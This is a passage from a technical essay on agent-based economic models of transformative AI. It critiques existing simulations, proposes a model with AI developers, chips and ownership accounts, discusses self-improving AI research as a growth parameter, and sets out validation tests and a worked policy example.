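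They explain the first result by saying that households spend less when they fear losing their jobs, and that nobody programmed the link to wages. But the program contains a formula that cuts spending and raises willingness to work when a household's economic mood worsens. Another formula controls how quickly that mood changes, and with the published settings, half of a change takes 3 to 14 periods to appear. How quickly simulated households would react to mass automation is therefore still partly the modeller's choice.

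In another test, Liu and colleagues told every simulated household in March 2020 that the United States had declared a national emergency over Covid. Simulated unemployment rose sharply and stayed high through 2021, much as it did in reality. But GPT-4o-mini's training data included accounts of the pandemic, so the model may have been reproducing them. Its training data can contain only speculation about life under transformative AI, so a simulated household that panics on hearing of full automation might only be reproducing a common prediction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the system mainly on simulated data.

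*AgentEconomist* offers even less evidence about behaviour. It is a research assistant that turns a user's idea into an experiment in a simulated economy, where language models play households based on American survey records. Human experts and other language models scored its research ideas on qualities such as novelty and economic soundness. Good scores mean it can suggest interesting experiments, but they don't measure whether its households behave like real ones.

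Mi and colleagues use much more data on real people. Their households are small neural networks that learned from American spending surveys for 2014–2018, and a language model appears only as a government adviser. They tested the networks on surveys from 2020–2024:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap between predicted and actual distributions of spending | 94.9% |
| The same for hours worked | 78.0% |
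| Error in predicting how each household's spending changed | 0.88 |
| The same for hours worked | 0.94 |

Predicting the average change for every household would give an error of 1, so the networks did only slightly better than that. The overlap in spending makes them look much more accurate because each prediction starts from what the household was already spending, and most households do not change their spending much.

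The networks did worst on people without work, who matter most for a study of automation. About 24 per cent of people in the test reported working no hours, but the networks predicted this for only 7 per cent. The networks also exaggerated the response to falling incomes. The typical household whose income fell cut its spending by about 3 per cent, while the networks predicted a cut of about 7.5 per cent.

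Mi and colleagues combined these households with a standard model of production and government finances. The combined model's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 per cent of actual output, consumption and capital. Such totals rarely change much in a year, so forecasting them this closely is easier than it sounds. The model did not predict the fall in output in 2020, but when Mi and colleagues imposed an 8 per cent cut in working hours for that year, it produced a 3.3 per cent fall in output and a rebound the next year.

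Mi and colleagues also simulated more government borrowing in the early years and compared the results with those of an established economic model. Consumption rose at first in both models, but output rose by 0.1 per cent in theirs and fell by 0.5 per cent in the established one. They say the comparison cannot show which model is right, because nobody observed the economy with the extra borrowing.

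In their last experiment, Mi and colleagues had a language model choose tax policies either directly or after testing them in the simulated economy. Testing raised GDP in 2025 by 8.9 per cent, or by 10.3 per cent in a version with an epidemic. But they measured these gains in the same simulation that had guided the choices. If the simulated households respond too strongly to taxes, the language model will choose policies that exploit this error, and the measured gains will include it.

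Better data on present-day people would not remove the main problem. A household whose income fell in 2018 could usually expect it to recover, which may be why its spending fell so little. If AI made the loss permanent, the same household might cut back much further, or less if it expected a generous basic income. The surveys contain no evidence on either case because nobody in them faced one, so a network that reproduced every surveyed household's behavior perfectly could still be wrong about both.

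Imitation is less of a problem when the simulated agent is an AI system. To learn how an AI-run firm would set prices, a modeller can put the actual system in charge of a simulated firm and observe its choices. But the result applies only to that system under those instructions, and its successor may behave differently.

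## Assembling and testing a model fit for transformative AI

A model of transformative AI needs production that can run without workers, AI developers whose research can speed itself up, and accounts that show who receives the income that workers lose. These parts affect one another, so a mistake in one can look like an effect of AI in another. This section proposes a small agent-based model that contains all three.

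### A minimal design

The agents are households, consumer-goods firms, machine makers (including chip makers), power companies, AI developers, banks, a government and outside owners. Outside owners can be foreign companies or AI systems that nobody owns, which are grouped together because both take income away from residents. The user decides whether outside owners reinvest that income or spend it on goods or computing power. AI workers have no balance sheets, because firms rent them from developers.

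| | Households | Firms | AI developers | Banks | Government | Outside owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, chips and unsold goods | | + | + | | | | + |
| Deposits | + | + | + | − | + | + | 0 |
| Loans | − | − | − | + | | | 0 |
| Government bonds | + | | | + | − | + | 0 |
| Shares | + | − | − | − | + | + | 0 |

A plus sign marks an asset, and a minus sign marks a debt or, for shares, the owners' claim on a company. Each month has nine steps:

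1. AI developers divide their chips among customers, training and research. Chance determines how many improvements the research yields.
2. Developers release new systems, which change the list of tasks that AI can do and the cost of each one.
3. Firms plan production from the recent trend in demand. For each task, they compare the cost of a person with the cost of AI, including the cost of checking its work and reorganising the business.
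4. Firms and developers look for finance. Banks decide whom to lend to, and households, the government and outside owners buy new shares.
5. Firms hire people and bid for computing power and electricity. If chips run short, their price rises and people keep more of the tasks.
6. Firms produce, then pay wages, AI fees, interest, taxes and dividends. The government pays benefits.
7. Households, the government and outside owners buy goods, and firms gain or lose customers.
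8. Companies that cannot pay their debts close, and their lenders and shareholders bear the losses. New companies enter if someone finances them.
9. New machines and chips arrive, and the program checks the accounts.

These variables connect the steps:

| Variable | What determines it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Effective computing power | Number of chips × efficiency of software | Training, and the number of AI workers |
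| AI capability, separately for research and for each type of task | Training and data | Research effort, and which tasks firms can automate |
| Research effort | Human researchers, AI researchers and chips for experiments | Efficiency of software and new chips |
| Output | Expected sales, up to the limit set by the scarcest essential input | Wages, profits and AI fees |
| Ownership | Saving, returns and inheritance | Who receives next month's profits |

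A monthly time step is short enough for shops and factories but too long for AI developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and that algorithms become between 3 and 10 times as efficient. Effective computing power would then grow 10- to 33-fold a year, or 21 to 34 per cent a month and about 5 to 7 per cent a week. Developers in the model should therefore make decisions weekly and everyone else monthly. If AI progress accelerates during a run, the program should shorten both steps.

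### AI progress as an outside scenario

The simpler way to run the model is to enter assumptions about how AI will improve. Korinek and colleagues provide three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. The first five rows of the table are inputs, and the model calculates the rest.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
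| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
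| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 per cent of human work (30 per cent × 40 per cent). Since labour receives 60 per cent of income, economy-wide productivity rises by only about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more because the capital stock also grows by 14 per cent. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and nearly all their differences appear after 2027.

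Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI. Each of the 3,259 people who answered every question in effect supplied another scenario. In half of these scenarios, GDP in 2030 is between 3 and 19 per cent above its level without AI.

The effect on wages depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to its price. The main runs assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent when its rental price rises by 1 per cent. In a robustness check where it grows by only 1 per cent, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 per cent lower than without AI instead of 10 per cent higher, because capital is scarce and its owners receive more of the gains. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, the average wage is 30 per cent higher.

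The other check varies how quickly wages in cognitive jobs adjust. In the main runs, the gap between the actual wage and the wage at which everyone would have a job halves in a year. If wages adjust at once, they fall by 42 per cent in the extreme scenario, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If the gap takes about seven years to halve, cognitive wages end up 3 per cent higher than without AI, and 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. The scenario's unemployment figure therefore depends largely on how fast wages are assumed to fall.

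An agent-based model should take from these scenarios what AI can do and how much it saves, but not the resulting GDP. Firms would then decide how widely to use AI, and the modeller could compare their choices with the adoption rates in the table. Because the scenarios leave out advances in robotics, AI can affect at most the 62 per cent of work in cognitive occupations. A user who wants to model near-total automation has to add a path for physical work.

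### What separate agents would add

The model behind these scenarios ignores the effect of layoffs on demand. It also does not follow individual workers and omits the extra demand from building data centres. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to the public, lists these last two limitations among the criticisms from economists who reviewed the model.

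Modelling firms separately would show the effects of uneven adoption. Suppose that making a product costs 100, half of it for work that AI can do, and that AI cuts the cost of that work by 55 per cent, as in the extreme scenario. If every firm uses AI for 60 per cent of that work, each has costs of 83.5. The average cost is the same if 60 per cent of firms use AI for all of that work and the rest use none, but adopters then have costs of 72.5 and the others 100. With a 20 per cent mark-up, adopters charge 87, and any firm without AI that matches this price loses money on every sale. The same average level of adoption can therefore lead to no bankruptcies or to many, which would also cause losses for banks.

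Job losses can also be local. *GATE* lets users choose only whether displaced workers move smoothly into other work or leave the labour force for good. Korinek and colleagues allow for a slow search, but workers who change occupation immediately earn the new occupation's full wage. In an agent-based model, AI could close a call centre that employs 200 of a town's 1,000 workers while builders elsewhere cannot find staff. The town's shops would lose sales, and some of the 200 might not be able to afford to move.

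This detail would also let a user test more kinds of policy. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* notes that most macroeconomic models of climate policy reduce every measure to an equivalent carbon tax. A model with individual workers and towns could compare retraining, help with moving house and loans to struggling firms without turning them all into one tax or subsidy.

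### AI progress generated inside the model

A scenario supplied from outside the model can include self-improving AI without explaining it. Korinek and colleagues say that any gains from self-improvement are "hard-coded" into their assumed productivity gains. Research responds to GDP in their model, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

Cunningham and colleagues set out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed:

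return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the section on innovation. Suppose this return is 1.5, a 1 per cent improvement in AI adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, and a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 1 per cent better. The product of these three numbers is 0.75, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI instead added 0.8 per cent to research effort, the product would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

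To apply this condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, which is too low, though the figure has been rising. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the return to research. Assuming research inputs have grown about threefold a year, that return is about 1 if algorithms improve threefold a year and 2.1 if they improve tenfold.

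Higher output can also pay for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years.

Acceleration might also be confined to AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs require. If AI becomes much better at optimising code but not at nursing or negotiation, research can accelerate while GDP barely changes. The proposed design therefore has separate capabilities for research and for each type of task.

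A useful experiment would first run the model with AI progress generated inside it and record the path of that progress. It would then test the same policy change in two versions of the model, one that still generates AI progress internally and one that follows the recorded path. If the policy causes a slump, developers in the first version may lose customers and buy fewer chips, which slows AI progress, while AI in the second version keeps improving as recorded. The difference between the two results measures how much the economy affects AI progress.

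### Six tests

Before using the model, a modeller should check it against cases with known answers. The numerical margins below are suggestions.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Every payment has a matching receipt, and every row of the balance sheet adds up to its total in every step, apart from rounding |
| AI switched off | The program reproduces the original K+S model |
| Full automation | The stock of machines grows by 18% a year, and labour's share of income approaches zero |
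| One scarce input | Growth stops accelerating, and output stays below the ceiling that the equations imply |
| Different closure | Policies keep the same ranking |
| Time step halved | GDP changes by less than 1%, and unemployment by less than half a percentage point |

Wossnig already automates the accounting test in a suite of 142 checks. Wossnig also chose the model's settings so that switching off the new parts reproduces an earlier version.

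These two tests conflict for the K+S model. Its new firms receive machines and money from no recorded source, so a program that reproduces it exactly cannot have balanced accounts. One solution is to record this start-up capital as a gift from an outside account, confirm that the results match, and then make investors pay for it. The comparison should use the original yearly periods and the same random draws. AI developers need their own stream of random numbers, since even one extra draw would change the draws for every other firm. The monthly version can match only average growth and unemployment.

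The growth rate in the full-automation test comes from Korinek and Suh's model, in which households invest 56 per cent of output. The modeller should first impose that investment rate, then run the model again with firms choosing their own. If growth is 18 per cent in the first run and 4 per cent in the second, production works correctly and weak expected sales account for the difference. The modeller should also compound monthly growth rates when converting them to annual ones, since 1.5 per cent a month is 19.6 per cent a year, not 18.

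For the scarce-input test, Cunningham and colleagues provide a case that is easy to check by hand. Suppose training an AI requires two processes that each account for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. A model that continues to accelerate beyond this point contains an error. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests another version, which limits how much research can happen at once. The modeller should also run a case where other inputs can easily replace the scarce one. Growth should then continue, which confirms that the program does not stop growth in every case.

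Halving the time step often exposes rules that accidentally depend on its length. If households spend each period's income in the next period, for example, money circulates twice as fast when periods are half as long. Rules should therefore refer to days or months, such as "expect the average demand of the past 30 days". When a modeller handles this well, the error from using discrete time steps can be very small. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the monthly approximation for the stock of ideas is within 0.02 percentage points of the exact answer by 2030.

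### A policy question put through the tests

Suppose a country imports its AI and puts a 30 per cent tax on the licence fees paid abroad. Should the government pay the revenue out to residents or save it in a public fund that buys shares?

The 4.0 per cent of output that this tax raises in Wossnig's model is just 30 per cent of the fees, which are 13.2 per cent of output by assumption. Doubling an input is a simple way to detect results that merely restate an assumption. If the result doubles too, the simulation has added little to what the user could have calculated by hand.

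The tests can reveal errors in the comparison between payments and the fund. Without licence fees there is no revenue, so both policies must give identical results. If machines do all the work, payments to residents can raise sales but cannot create jobs, so any rise in employment is an error. If chips are essential and their supply is fixed, higher spending should mostly raise the price of computing power. If halving the time step makes payments more effective, money is probably circulating too fast.

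The closure test is the hardest one to pass. Suppose many people are unemployed and firms produce whatever they can sell. Residents spend 85 per cent of the payments, which adds 3.4 per cent of output to demand. If people then spend 55 per cent of each round of extra income, output rises by about 7.6 per cent. A fund that buys existing shares adds nothing directly. If everyone has a job and investment absorbs all saving, the fund adds up to 4 per cent of output to investment, while the payments add only 0.6 per cent. Payments are better for output in the first case and the fund is better in the second, so the model can't be used to rank the two policies for all conditions.

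The model could still be used to find the unemployment rate above which payments raise output by more than the fund does over ten years. In the proposed design, firms produce for expected sales until they run out of workers, machines or chips, so either demand or capacity can limit output during a run. The threshold depends on hiring, lending and how quickly new machines arrive, so it can't be read off any single setting. A government could compare it with actual unemployment, but the comparison would be of little use if the threshold moved from 5 to 25 per cent whenever the modeller changed a forecasting rule.

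### Too many parts to pin down?

Critics of agent-based models would object that nobody could find the right parameter values for so many parts. If 30 parameters are uncertain and each has only two plausible values, there are more than a billion combinations. At one second per run, trying each once would take 34 years. Liu and colleagues similarly complain that experts must recalibrate hand-written rules for every new setting. Adding companies and markets also means deciding how the companies compete. *GATE* uses a single planner partly to avoid potentially arbitrary choices about market structure.

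The best reply is to start with small models that each test one mechanism. The employment formula from the section on wages and spending and the condition for self-sustaining AI progress each have only three parameters. A modeller can understand each one fully, then join two at a time and look for results that neither produces alone. Production, research, demand, ownership and finance make ten such pairs.

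Many settings may also turn out to matter little. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 in one world where AI only assists people and another where it can replace them. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher when AI could replace people. The gap depended mainly on how many AI agents a given amount of computing power could run and how much the economy invested in computing. In about 2 per cent of simulations, growth was slower when AI could replace people, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. These two settings are therefore worth varying first.

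Small models cannot replace the full one for every question. In a slump that slows AI progress, households spend less, AI developers cannot repay their loans, and research loses its funding. A model with only two of the three mechanisms involved (demand, finance and research) cannot represent this whole sequence. But a modeller who has already studied each pair can tell which links are well understood and which appear only when all three mechanisms operate together.
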